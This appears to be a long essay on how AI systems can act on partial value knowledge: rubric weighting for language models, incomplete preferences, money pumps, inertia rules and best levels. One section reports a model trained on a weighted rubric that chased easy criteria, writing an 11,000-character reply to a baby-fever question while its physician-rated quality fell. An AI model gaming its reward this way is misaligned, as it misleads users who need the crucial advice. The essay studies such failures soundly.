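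Exact weights define a straight line through the centre of the plane, with improvements above it and worse changes below it. If one unit of diversity is worth two units of revenue, the line passes through (2, −1), where the gain in revenue exactly offsets the loss of diversity, and slopes downward at 26.6 degrees. If one unit of diversity is worth half a unit of revenue, the line passes through (1, −2) and slopes downward at 63.4 degrees. A designer who knows only that the weight lies between these two values can't judge changes in the 36.9 degrees between the lines, or in the matching wedge on the other side of the centre. The two wedges cover 73.7 of the 360 degrees, so about 80% of changes are settled. The share of all changes that the designer can approve rises from 25% to 40%, out of the 50% that are improvements.

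If the ratio of the weights lies between $1/K$ and $K$, the share of changes settled is

$$\frac{3}{2}-\frac{\arctan K}{90^\circ}.$$

This is 97% for $K=1.1$, 63% for $K=5$ and 56% for $K=10$. A very loose bound therefore adds little in this setting.

With any number of attributes, if no unit of one is ever worth more than $K$ units of another, a change is an improvement whenever the total gains are more than $K$ times the total losses. This is true even under the weights least favorable to the change, which give every attribute that falls the highest permitted weight and every attribute that rises the lowest. The weights may also vary from state to state, so value need not be a weighted sum. The bound only has to hold at every state on the straight line between the old state and the new one, because every small step along that line has the same ratio of gains to losses.

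The recommender can move to its best state, (5, 5, 5, 5), under any bound below 3, because the gains are three times the losses. With looser bounds, the best permitted state is still better than under the no-worsening rule:

| Bound on the weights | Value of the best permitted state |
|---|---|
| None (the no-worsening rule) | 19.48 |
| Factor of 10 | 19.69 |
| Factor of 5 | 19.88 |
| Just under 3 | 20 |

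But a rule that permits more can also lead to a worse outcome when the system optimizes a bad proxy. If the system optimizes only ad revenue, the platform ends at 18.90 under the no-worsening rule. With a bound of 2, the system can trade away diversity and well-being for revenue until the gains are only twice the losses, and the platform ends at 18.60. That is still better than the start, as the bound guarantees, but worse than without the extra knowledge about tradeoffs. To benefit from that knowledge, the designer also has to use it to choose among the permitted states.

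### Asking only what the choice requires

Decision analysts have methods for working with partial knowledge of weights and asking for more only when necessary. In robust ordinal regression, a person compares a few familiar options, and the analyst keeps every value function that fits those comparisons. One option is "necessarily" at least as good as another if all of these functions score it at least as high, and "possibly" so if at least one does. Knowing only the directions is the special case in which the person hasn't compared any options yet.

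Minimax regret is another method for recommending an option while the weights are uncertain. For each option, the analyst calculates the most the person could lose by choosing it instead of the best alternative, under any weights that are still possible. The analyst then recommends the option with the smallest such loss. If that loss is too large, the analyst asks the person another question.

The four cars show how this works, with weights that add up to 1:

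| Car | Largest loss, knowing only directions | Largest loss, knowing the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52 | 52 |
| 3 | 71 | 11 |
| 7 | 96 | 87 |
| 8 | 99 | 84 |

With only the directions, the method recommends car 2, the wrong one. If the buyer then ranks the four attributes in the order listed, which takes at most five comparisons, the recommendation changes to car 3, and she can't lose more than 11 points by following it. If she also confirms, in one more question, that the first attribute is worth at least twice as much as the third, car 3 is the best choice for every set of weights that fits her answers. This takes at most six questions about tradeoffs, while determining three weights to within 1% would take 21.

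The questions needed to make a choice depend on the options. Adding a new car to the list could make more questions necessary, so a system that keeps finding new options may have to keep asking.

### Weights in rubrics for language models

AI developers face the same choice when they train language models with rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, such as "recommends calling an ambulance", each with a known direction. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the usual method, in which another model checks each criterion and the reward is a weighted sum of the results. The alternative is to show the judging model the whole list and have it give a single score, which avoids setting the weights by hand.

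Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, compared ways of weighting criteria on six benchmarks where the task is to pick the better of two answers. Equal weights picked the better answer 58 to 81% of the time. Asking GPT-4.1 to state the weights directly changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 percentage points. Asking it which criterion in each pair matters more, and deriving weights from its answers, improved accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points. This method assigns the same ratio to every judgment instead of asking how much more important one criterion is, and all the ratios of 2 or more that they tried worked about equally well. They tuned the ratio for each benchmark, which may have exaggerated the gains slightly. Asking about each pair in both orders takes at least 90 queries for ten criteria.

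The weights also mattered in training. Yang and colleagues trained three small models and measured how often an AI judge preferred their answers to a reference model's, with a correction for length:

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Weights from pairwise judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 46.4% |

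Equal weights improved every model, but better weights at least doubled the improvement.

Other comparisons found smaller effects. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested equal weights, the official weights supplied with a benchmark, and weights that a small network had learned from labelled data. The official weights ranked fewer groups of answers perfectly than equal weights did in four of ten settings. The learned weights ranked more groups perfectly than equal weights did in nine of the ten, by 0.4 to 5.2 points. But the benchmark based its correct ranking on the number of criteria each answer met, so equal weights were right by definition. The learned weights helped by correcting for the judging model, which scores some criteria much more decisively than others.

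Equal weights don't give criteria equal influence when the scores differ in this way, which is why Dawes first put his measurements on a common scale. Fan and colleagues made the equivalent correction by rescaling the scores so that meeting any criterion added the same amount on average, but the share of perfectly ranked groups fell from 75% to 70% in one test. Rescaling also magnified the random errors on criteria that the judge could barely assess.

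Choosing good criteria may matter more than weighting them. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only how the verdicts were combined. No alternative improved accuracy by more than 0.3 points, and some reduced it by up to 1.7. Criteria written with the paper's method beat criteria written from the question alone by 3.7 to 7.0 points on five of six benchmarks. This fits Dawes's view that the skill lies in choosing the variables. However, the original scheme already used importance scores from 1 to 5, so the paper didn't test equal weights.

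Developers can also learn weights without asking anyone for them. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes fitting the weights to an AI model's rankings of whole answers. For two of the three models tested, the result agreed with standard reward models on questions of helpfulness and harm about as often as those reward models agreed with one another. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) assume only that meeting each criterion is evidence of higher quality, then estimate how strong that evidence is. Training with these estimates led to scores 1.7 points higher than training with summed rubric points.

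### When training exploits a weighted sum

Most of these tests rank answers that a model has already written. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead reports on a model trained hard to raise a weighted sum of medical criteria. The model's score on the benchmark's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which ask whether the answer gets the important decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

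The paper's explanation resembles the flat budget. Each criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward however hard it is to meet, so the model pursues the easiest points. When the researchers edited the original model's answers, mentioning an extra checklist item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Reweighting the rubric left the physicians' score at 25.3, though this tested only one alternative set of weights. Keeping the wording of the criteria but giving credit only when a whole group of them was met raised the score to 34.9, and letting the judge score the whole list at once raised it to 36.7. Both changes make the scoring less additive, so a model can no longer make up for missing one crucial criterion by meeting several trivial ones.

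Neither change brought the model back to 54.1. One of the physicians' criteria in the fever case required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long answer, and reweighting can't protect something the rubric leaves out. The effect also varied by subject, with the same kind of training lowering the corresponding score by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but raising it by 16.0 in writing.

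## What should an agent do when directions leave the choice open?

Rough weights settle many comparisons that directions leave open. But a designer may not have rough weights, and people who have thought hard about two outcomes sometimes still can't say which is better. A system facing such a pair still has to choose, even if it chooses to leave things as they are. Economists and philosophers have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly as a question about incomplete preferences.

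### Unanimity among value functions

Standard utility theory assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a theory without this assumption, which he found "hard to accept even from a normative viewpoint". Under his other assumptions, some utility function still gives the better option the higher number whenever the person has a preference. (One of his further theorems was false as stated, and Aumann (1964) published a correction.)

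A single function also ranks options that the person doesn't rank. In the recommender, the sum of the four attributes correctly gives every dominating state a higher number than the state it dominates. But it also puts (5, 5, 5, 5) above the starting state, (2, 2, 6, 6), and directions alone don't justify that ranking.

A set of functions avoids this problem. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) gives the definition. A set $\mathcal U$ represents a preference if, for any two options $x$ and $y$,

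$$x \text{ is at least as good as } y \iff u(x)\ge u(y)\text{ for every } u \text{ in } \mathcal U.$$

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that such a set exists for preferences over lotteries that satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory except completeness. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. When outcomes are certain, any transitive preference has such a set. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) credits this result to Evren and Ok.

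*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets an incomplete preference as unanimity among complete ones. It works like a committee in which each member ranks all the options, but the committee ranks two options only if all the members agree on their order.

For someone who knows only the directions, the largest possible committee contains every monotone value function. Functions that aren't monotone are excluded because each would rank some state below one that it dominates. Each further fact about tradeoffs removes some members. For example, if a unit of diversity is never worth more than two units of revenue, every function that values it at five units is removed. When all the remaining members have the same ranking, the preference is complete.

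In the recommender, a much smaller committee of four members, each of whom cares about a single attribute, gives the same verdicts as the full committee when outcomes are certain. Their verdicts differ under risk, because the four members compare only the average of each attribute, while the full committee approves a lottery only if it stochastically dominates the alternative.

### Unranked is different from equally good

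When a person prefers neither of two options, the usual test of whether they are equally good or unranked is to improve one slightly. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the two were equally good, adding a dollar to the egg would make it the better option. If the person still prefers neither, they have what philosophers call a preferential gap.

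The recommender's start and (5, 5, 5, 5) pass this test for a gap. Raising revenue at the start from 2 to 2.1 is a clear improvement, but directions still don't rank the improved state against (5, 5, 5, 5). A single score can't represent this, because it would have to give (5, 5, 5, 5) the same number as both the start and the improved start, and the improved start must score higher than the start.

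A gap can have two causes. Sometimes, as with (5, 5, 5, 5) and (10, 0, 0, 0), the designer doesn't know the tradeoffs, and one question would close the gap. In other cases, the people being asked have a gap in their own preferences.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that in many such cases the options are "on a par". Parity is a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equally good. It holds between options that are very different in kind but roughly similar in overall value, such as a career in law and one in music. Chang denies that uncertainty explains all of these cases. Someone who has just tasted two teas knows whether she enjoys one more than the other. She may still find that neither tastes better, and that slightly improving one wouldn't change this.

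A sceptic could answer that the taster is merely unsure of her ranking. The dispute matters in practice because asking her more questions would help if she is unsure, but not if the options are on a par.

### Picking freely or staying put

The most permissive rule lets an agent choose any option unless it prefers another available one. The economist Amartya Sen called this maximising, to distinguish it from optimising, which requires an option at least as good as every alternative. Such an option may not exist when preferences are incomplete. In the recommender, maximising permits every frontier state, from (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20, down to (10, 0, 0, 0), worth 10.

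In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), the economist Bewley proposed a more conservative rule, inertia. An agent keeps the status quo unless it prefers the alternative. For Bewley, a person who doesn't know the relevant probabilities makes a new bet only if it looks better under every set of probabilities she considers reasonable. If we replace probabilities with attributes, inertia is the no-worsening rule with a baseline that moves to the system's current state.

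People seem to behave similarly. In *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, Gerasimou (2012) uses incomplete preferences to explain why people put off decisions and favour the status quo.

### The money pump

Picking freely can leave an agent worse off when it makes several choices in a row. Suppose it prefers A to A-minus, a slightly worse version of A, but can't rank B against either. It may swap A for B, because it doesn't consider B worse, and then swap B for A-minus for the same reason. After two permitted swaps, it has something worse than it started with. Thornley credits this example, a kind of "money pump", to Chang's 1997 work.

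Suppose the recommender has three options that differ only in revenue and diversity, written in that order. A is (2, 6), B is (3, 5) and A-minus is (2, 5.5). Switching from A to B gains one unit of revenue and loses one unit of diversity. Switching from B to A-minus loses that unit of revenue but regains only half a unit of diversity.

The loss can be much larger. From (2, 6), the platform could move to (7, 0), which has more revenue, and then to (0, 1), which has more diversity. Each swap improves one attribute, but the platform ends up worse on both. If a system is allowed to make any swap that isn't clearly worse, whoever controls the offers can lead it to almost any outcome.

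Inertia blocks the first swap, because (3, 5) doesn't dominate (2, 6). In general, if an agent accepts only swaps that are improvements, no sequence of swaps can leave it worse off than it started.

Thornley proposes a less restrictive rule, under which an agent never chooses an option worse than one it turned down earlier. The platform can then move to (3, 5) but not from there to (2, 5.5), because that is worse than the (2, 6) it gave up.

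He also proves that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, if those preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee its later choices. Suppose the agent gave up X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy causes a conflict only if Y is worse than X and the agent prefers Y to Z. But then Z is also worse than X, and an agent that foresaw a choice between two worse options wouldn't have given up X.

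The extra freedom is useful when a system can reach an improvement only through an unranked option. Suppose the platform can reach (2.5, 6) only by first moving to (3, 5). A system that applies inertia to each swap won't make that first move, so it misses a change that would have raised revenue without reducing diversity. It could avoid this by evaluating whole plans instead of single swaps.

### Is it irrational to have gaps?

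In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that rational preferences must be complete. He accepts that the simple money pump doesn't show this, because the agent doesn't have to make both swaps. A person trying to exploit the agent might merely trade B for A and gain nothing.

He also argues that a rational agent would refuse the first swap, because giving up A might lead to A-minus, which is worse, and can't lead to anything better than A.

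But the same caution exposes the agent to a different pump. Suppose the platform is at (2, 6) and receives up to four offers. Accepting one ends the sequence.

| Offer | State if the system accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 5.9) |
| 2 | (2, 5.8) |
| 3 | (3, 5) |
| 4 | (3, 4.9) |
| Refuse all four | (2, 6) |

The agent knows all this in advance and reasons backwards:

1. At the fourth offer it would choose between (3, 4.9) and (2, 6), which are unranked, so it might choose either.
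2. At the third offer, refusing could therefore lead to (3, 4.9), which is worse than (3, 5), and couldn't lead to anything better than (3, 5). The cautious agent would accept.
3. At the second offer, the choice is in effect between (2, 5.8) and (3, 5). These are unranked, so it might choose either.
4. At the first offer, refusing could therefore lead to (2, 5.8), which is worse than (2, 5.9), and would not lead to anything better. The cautious agent accepts.

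It ends at (2, 5.9), though it could have kept (2, 6) by refusing everything. Here its preferences and its caution force the loss.

An agent that follows Thornley's policy avoids this problem because it never accepts an option worse than one it has refused. After refusing (2, 5.9), it will not accept (2, 5.8), and after refusing (3, 5), it will not accept (3, 4.9). Refusing the first offer therefore carries no risk.

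Gustafsson's best reply is that options an agent no longer has shouldn't affect what it does now. When the agent decides whether to accept (2, 5.8), the earlier offer of (2, 5.9) is gone, and Gustafsson regards considering it as a form of the sunk-cost mistake. He assumes that only the options still available matter, an assumption that Thornley's policy violates.

This is a serious objection to the policy as an account of ideal rationality. It has less force against a designer who wants a safe system, because the designer can build one that remembers what it gave up. Thornley asks whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences, not whether they should. AI safety researchers had often cited theorems to show that agents that don't maximise expected utility will choose dominated strategies. Thornley points out that these theorems either aren't about dominated strategies or don't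 cover incomplete preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and the remaining axioms also assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley also concludes that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time, using the example of a choice between a scuba holiday and a safari. He adds that his solution makes the link between what an agent prefers and what it may rationally choose more complicated than people usually assume.

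*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns the defence into a general rule. From the plans that are acceptable now, the agent follows one that none of the others beat at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent that uses this rule and reasons backwards never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about events. Inertia applied to single swaps also avoids sure losses, but it missed the sure gain at (2.5, 6).

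One worry about such rules is that an agent that keeps avoiding options it turned down may gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but before that it could have chosen either. Petersen also proves that an agent that doesn't foresee its later choices completes none of its preferences if no new options appear, and that its preferences always stay partly incomplete if some do.

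A critic could reply that an agent that settles on a plan at the start still fills the gaps in its directions, only earlier. This seems right as a description of its behaviour. A designer who wanted the agent to stay open to people's later decisions would therefore gain little from leaving those gaps.

### Do gaps last?

An agent might have reason to fill the gaps in its preferences even if they aren't irrational. Wentworth and Lorell argue this in *Why Not Subagents?*, using the example of two friends who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Wentworth had earlier argued that such a pair could keep its incomplete preferences without losing anything.

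| Topping | Worth to David | Worth to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose they will order 100 pizzas. Half start as mushroom, with an offer to change to anchovy, and half start as anchovy, with an offer to change to pepperoni. If both use their vetoes, they get 50 mushroom and 50 anchovy pizzas. If they agree in advance to give up their vetoes, they get 50 anchovy and 50 pepperoni. The agreement in effect replaces 50 mushroom pizzas with 50 pepperoni, and they are each better off by 0.5 per pizza on average.

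The two offers needn't be equally common. If there were twice as many chances to change anchovy to pepperoni, David could accept a random half of them and keep the number of anchovy pizzas the same. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to commit to a more complete set.

This is a drawback of inertia. If David's and John's satisfaction are two attributes, a rule against worsening either one, applied to each swap separately, forbids both kinds of change. But the agreement as a whole is better under every monotone value function, so directions alone justify it.

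The agent may not need to fill the gaps in its preferences to get this benefit. Petersen denies that incomplete preferences force an agent into dominated strategies. The agent in the pizza example loses because it looks at one swap at a time. If it compared whole policies, it could accept the agreement without deciding whether anchovy is better than pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a related oddity, that their agents ignore the future when they trade but plan ahead when they sign contracts. They reply that the foresight might come from a designer or a training process instead of the short-sighted agent. That is plausible for AI systems, so a developer who trains a system to apply inertia should check whether further training removes it. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that David and John expect the same offers, since otherwise the two might not agree on terms.

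Risk creates a separate difficulty. Suppose an agent must choose between (2, 2) for certain and a coin flip between (6, 0) and (0, 6). The flip averages (3, 3), so anyone who uses a weighted sum prefers it, whatever the weights. But neither (6, 0) nor (0, 6) dominates (2, 2). The committee of single-attribute members would therefore choose the flip while knowing that it wouldn't prefer either result to (2, 2).

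Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, treats this as a violation of a plausible principle: if one lottery is better than another, some result of the first must be better than some result of the second. He proves that, for incomplete preferences over a sufficiently rich range of outcomes, the principle conflicts with Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. In a companion paper, *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2024), Lederman asks whether a puzzle of this kind shows that rational preferences must be complete.

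Requiring a ranking to hold under every monotone function avoids the problem in this example, because some of these functions rank (2, 2) above the flip. But such a strict requirement ranks far fewer lotteries.

### The order of the offers

Inertia protects an agent from being led to a worse position, but the agent's final position depends on the order in which improvements arrive. Suppose a platform starts at (3, 3) and will receive two offers, (4, 3) and (3, 6), both of which dominate the starting point.

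| Order of the offers | What the system does | Final state | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3), then (3, 6) | accepts, then refuses | (4, 3) | 7 |
| (3, 6), then (4, 3) | accepts, then refuses | (3, 6) | 9 |

Accepting (4, 3) raises the baseline for revenue to 4, which rules out (3, 6). The system follows its own rule whichever option it takes first, but if value is the sum of the two numbers, taking (3, 6) first gains three times as much as taking (4, 3) first.

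Whoever sets the order of proposals therefore influences the result. In the recommender, an advertising team that proposes first could use all the slack for revenue, and the diversity team's proposals would then fail because they would undo part of that gain. The reverse could happen if the diversity team went first. An AI system that searches for its own improvements sets the order itself, so the proxy it uses affects the result.

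Under inertia, someone who controls the offers can choose which attributes gain but can't push any attribute below its starting level. Under the rule that permits any swap that isn't clearly worse, they could push the platform to (0, 1).

Keeping the original start as the baseline removes this effect. The system at (4, 3) may then move to (3, 6), because neither attribute falls below 3. But a fixed baseline brings back the money pump among the states above it. The system could go from (3, 6) to (4, 3) and then to (3, 5), and every step would satisfy the rule. It would end up with one less unit of diversity and no gain in the other attribute.

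Adding Thornley's policy blocks the last step, since (3, 5) is worse than (3, 6), which the system gave up. The combination guarantees that the system ends no lower than it started on any attribute and never accepts something worse than an option it passed up. It still leaves open whether the system finishes at (4, 3) or (3, 6). Whoever makes the last offer now influences that outcome, instead of whoever makes the first.

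If the system can wait, considering the offers together would remove the effect of their order. Someone or something would then have to make the open choice between (4, 3) and (3, 6).

### Who should decide?

If the system makes an open choice, the result depends on the proxy or on chance. That may be acceptable when every option dominates the baseline and little is at stake. But staying at the baseline favours whichever attributes happened to start high, so it isn't neutral.

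Chang proposes that people should decide the hard cases. An AI system would rank the options where it could, identify those that are on a par and refer them to a person or a committee. She thinks people shouldn't toss a coin when the options in a serious matter are on a par. They can commit to an option by putting themselves behind it, and she holds that this gives them a new reason to choose it. They can also "drift", which means choosing an option without committing to it.

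Suppose the people who run the platform commit to diversity and choose (3, 6) over (4, 3). The system then gives diversity just enough extra weight to settle that case, and uses the new weight in later cases. If they merely drift into (3, 6), the system carries out the choice but doesn't change its weights.

Chang also holds that a system can't replace the commitment with a prediction, however accurate, because the new reason exists only if people commit. This argument depends on a contested view about where value comes from. Someone who rejects that view might still want people to decide, but would have less reason to object to an accurate prediction.

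An agent that knows only the directions can't refer every open case to people, because with ten independent attributes, directions leave 99.8% of random pairs unranked. Most of these pairs are probably unranked because the designer lacks information, and a few questions about tradeoffs could settle many of them. The small-improvement test can help identify the rest. If people can't choose between two options, and still can't after one is slightly improved, asking the same questions again is unlikely to help.

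This works only if people are allowed to say that they can't compare two options. Developers who train language models on human choices usually make people pick one response from each pair. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that someone who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to an AI, because she may choose differently when she sees the same pair again.

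In their model, treating her gaps as errors makes the AI less likely to defer to her. An AI that helps a fully rational person always remains under her supervision. If she seems less than fully rational, it remains under her supervision only if it takes account of its uncertainty about what she wants. The mistake could therefore lead a system to overrule her in the cases where her judgment matters most. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also recommends representations that allow for gaps. It argues that learning a single reward function is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on a common scale.

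Each commitment also limits what the tradeoff weights can be. Choosing (3, 6) over (4, 3) gives up one unit of revenue for three of diversity, so if value is a weighted sum, a unit of diversity must be worth at least a third of a unit of revenue. This rules out every value function on the committee that gives diversity a lower weight. Someone who commits in enough hard cases will have specified most of the tradeoffs that the no-worsening rule was meant to let them leave open, but only for choices that actually arose.

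## When does "more is better" stop being true?

All of these rules depend on the directions being correct. A no-worsening rule can guarantee an improvement only if more of each attribute stays better in every state the system passes through. But many attributes have a best level beyond which more is worse, such as body temperature, the dose of a medicine, or the number of notifications an app sends in a day.

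The guarantee fails only when the sign changes, so that more of a feature lowers value. Diminishing returns don't break it, because value levels off but never falls and so is still monotone. Suppose the recommender's users like more diversity up to 6.5, and above that the feed feels random. From (2, 2, 6, 6), the rule allows the system to use all its slack to raise diversity to 7.48. Diversity was 0.5 below its best level and is now 0.98 above it. If overshooting is as bad as falling short by the same amount, the system has made the platform worse without breaking the rule.

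### Can AI agents handle a best level?

In biology, homeostasis means keeping a variable near its best level. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) tests whether AI agents can do this in small simulated rooms. In one version, eating more is always better, while in another, the agent loses points for being too hungry or too full. The agents included GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, and several versions of DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, each trained for about a million steps.

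| Environment | Random moves | Best DQN version | GPT-4o-mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More food is always better | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Same, with dangerous tiles | −1.15 | 19.81 | 19.85 | 19.89 |
| Food has a best level | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink both have a best level | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

When more of an attribute was always good or always bad, both agents matched the hand-written rules. When food had a best level, they did about as badly as an agent that moved at random. GPT-4o-mini ran only once in each environment, and we can't tell from the averages whether the agents ate too much or too little.

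Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave language models a task consisting only of numbers. At each of 100 steps, GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku chose how much to add to a level that also drifted at random. The model earned a point per unit added and lost ten points per unit of deviation whenever the level was more than ten units from its target. With one level to control, both models largely succeeded. With two, they often did well for many steps and then drove one level far past its target. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini ended almost 11,000 units above a target of 100. Near the end, it was earning about 300 points per step for adding more and losing over 100,000 per step for the excess.

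The models failed even though they had the information they needed, including the best level. Similar failures may also occur when there is no best level. In another test, more of both objectives was always better and balancing them earned a bonus, but Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into one objective from the 11th step of one run. Pihlakas and Kuriakose report examples and patterns, not failure rates, and both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

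### Measuring closeness to the best level

A defender of directions can reply that the designer chose the wrong attribute. Closeness to the best temperature has a single direction, even though temperature doesn't. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) defines an agent's "homeostatic deficit" in this way, where $s$ lists the agent's internal variables and $s^*$ their best levels:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s - s^*\rVert^2.$$

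A smaller deficit is always better, but calculating it requires knowing the best levels, $s^*$. Specifying these for 20 attributes at 1% precision takes 133 bits, slightly more than the 126 bits for the tradeoff weights of a sum. If a designer sets the best level of diversity at 8 when it is really 6.5, the rule again permits the harmful move to 7.48.

The questions are still easier than questions about tradeoffs, because each concerns only one attribute, such as whether more diversity would be better when diversity is at 5. As with weights, repeatedly halving the range takes seven questions per attribute, or 140 for all 20.

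The formula also requires judgments beyond the best level of each variable. It adds deviations across variables, which requires tradeoff weights, and it treats too much and too little as equally bad. A designer can avoid both judgments by listing shortfall and excess as separate attributes, as Pihlakas does with hunger and overeating. If the best level of diversity is 6.5, raising it from 6 to 6.8 then removes a shortfall of 0.5 but creates an excess of 0.3, so the rule forbids the change even though 6.8 is closer to the best level.

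Another option is to accept anything within a range. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose replacing optimisation with satisficing, or settling for good enough, and using social and planetary boundaries to guide AI development. Someone has to set those boundaries. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) gives each of an agent's internal variables a minimum and a maximum, and specifying both to 1% precision takes about 12 bits per variable. The framework also needs a tradeoff weight, which sets how much leaving the range counts relative to the agent's task.

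### Directions that depend on other attributes

Sometimes the direction of one attribute depends on another. Wider reach is good for an accurate post and bad for a false one. The decision analysts Keeney and Raiffa (1976) gave a name to the condition that rules this out. A set of attributes $X$ is preferentially independent of the remaining attributes $Y$ if, for any values $x_1, x_2$ of $X$ and $y_1, y_2$ of $Y$,

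$$(x_1, y_1) \succeq (x_2, y_1) \iff (x_1, y_2) \succeq (x_2, y_2),$$

where $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as". In other words, whether $x_1$ is better than $x_2$ never depends on the other attributes. An attribute has a direction that holds in all circumstances only if it meets this condition. Reach doesn't, because changing the post from accurate to false reverses the answer.

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) presents a way to record directions that depend on other attributes. For each attribute, people name its parents, which are the other attributes that can affect its direction. They then give the direction for every combination of the parents' values, other things equal. In one of the paper's examples, a diner prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. In another, the best shirt colour depends on whether the jacket and trousers match.

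Each added parent doubles the number of directions to specify. For 20 yes-or-no attributes:

| Parents of each attribute | Directions to specify |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 1 | 40 |
| 3 | 160 |
| 5 | 640 |
| All 19 others | 10,485,760 |

With three parents each, the directions already take more bits than the weights of a sum. Naming the parents takes about ten more bits per attribute, or almost 200 in all, because there are 969 ways to choose three attributes out of 19.

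The last row requires attributes to be parents of one another, and such loops can make the answers contradictory. Suppose someone wants attribute B to match A, but wants A to differ from B. In every state, changing one of them is an improvement, and four improvements lead back to the original state. Boutilier and colleagues therefore concentrate on networks without loops, which need at most 1,048,575 directions for 20 attributes.

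Conditional directions can also rank states that fixed directions leave open. If accuracy is always good and reach is good only for accurate posts, the four possible posts have a complete order:

1. accurate with wide reach
2. accurate with narrow reach
3. false with narrow reach
4. false with wide reach

Replacing a widely read false post with an accurate one that few people see is an improvement, because reducing the false post's reach is an improvement and so is then correcting it. A no-worsening rule that treats more reach as always better would forbid this replacement but permit spreading the false post further.

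Checking whether one state is better than another means finding a chain of improvements from the worse state to the better one, which can be hard. *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (2012) notes that the problem is NP-complete for one class of networks with yes-or-no attributes, so no known method solves every case quickly. With fixed directions, the check takes only one comparison per attribute.

A designer can sometimes remove the dependence by redefining the attributes, but has to know about it first. For example, reach can be split into reach for accurate posts, where more is always better, and reach for false posts, where more is always worse. Each of these attributes needs only one bit.

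### When moving closer to the ideal does harm

Directions can also reverse because of how the world works, even if people's values are simple. Economists knew that, under certain conditions, an economy is efficient when every price equals marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Lipsey and Lancaster (1956) showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* that this doesn't mean governments should bring prices closer to cost wherever they can, though that had seemed to follow. If something prevents one of the conditions for efficiency from being met, they wrote, the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". This seems to have shocked economists, according to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008).

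*A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) quotes Lancaster's example with three sectors: a competitive one, a monopoly that nobody can change, and a monopoly whose price the government regulates. Lancaster found that the regulated price should generally be above marginal cost.

As a numerical example, suppose there are 90 hours of labour and a unit of any good takes one hour to make, at a cost of 1. The monopoly charges 2 for its good, and its profits go back to people as income. People spend a third of their income on each good, and value is the product of the three amounts. If every price equalled cost, people would get 30 units of each good, for a value of 27,000.

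| Regulated price | Competitive good | Monopoly's good | Regulated good | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22,781 |
| 1.33 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 24,000 |
| 1 (equal to cost) | 36 | 18 | 36 | 23,328 |

The best regulated price is 1.33. Cutting it to 1 would satisfy one more condition of the ideal economy but reduce value, because the cheaper good would draw labour away from both other sectors, and the monopoly was already producing too little. The best regulated price depends on the monopoly's price. If the monopoly charged 1, the best regulated price would also be 1.

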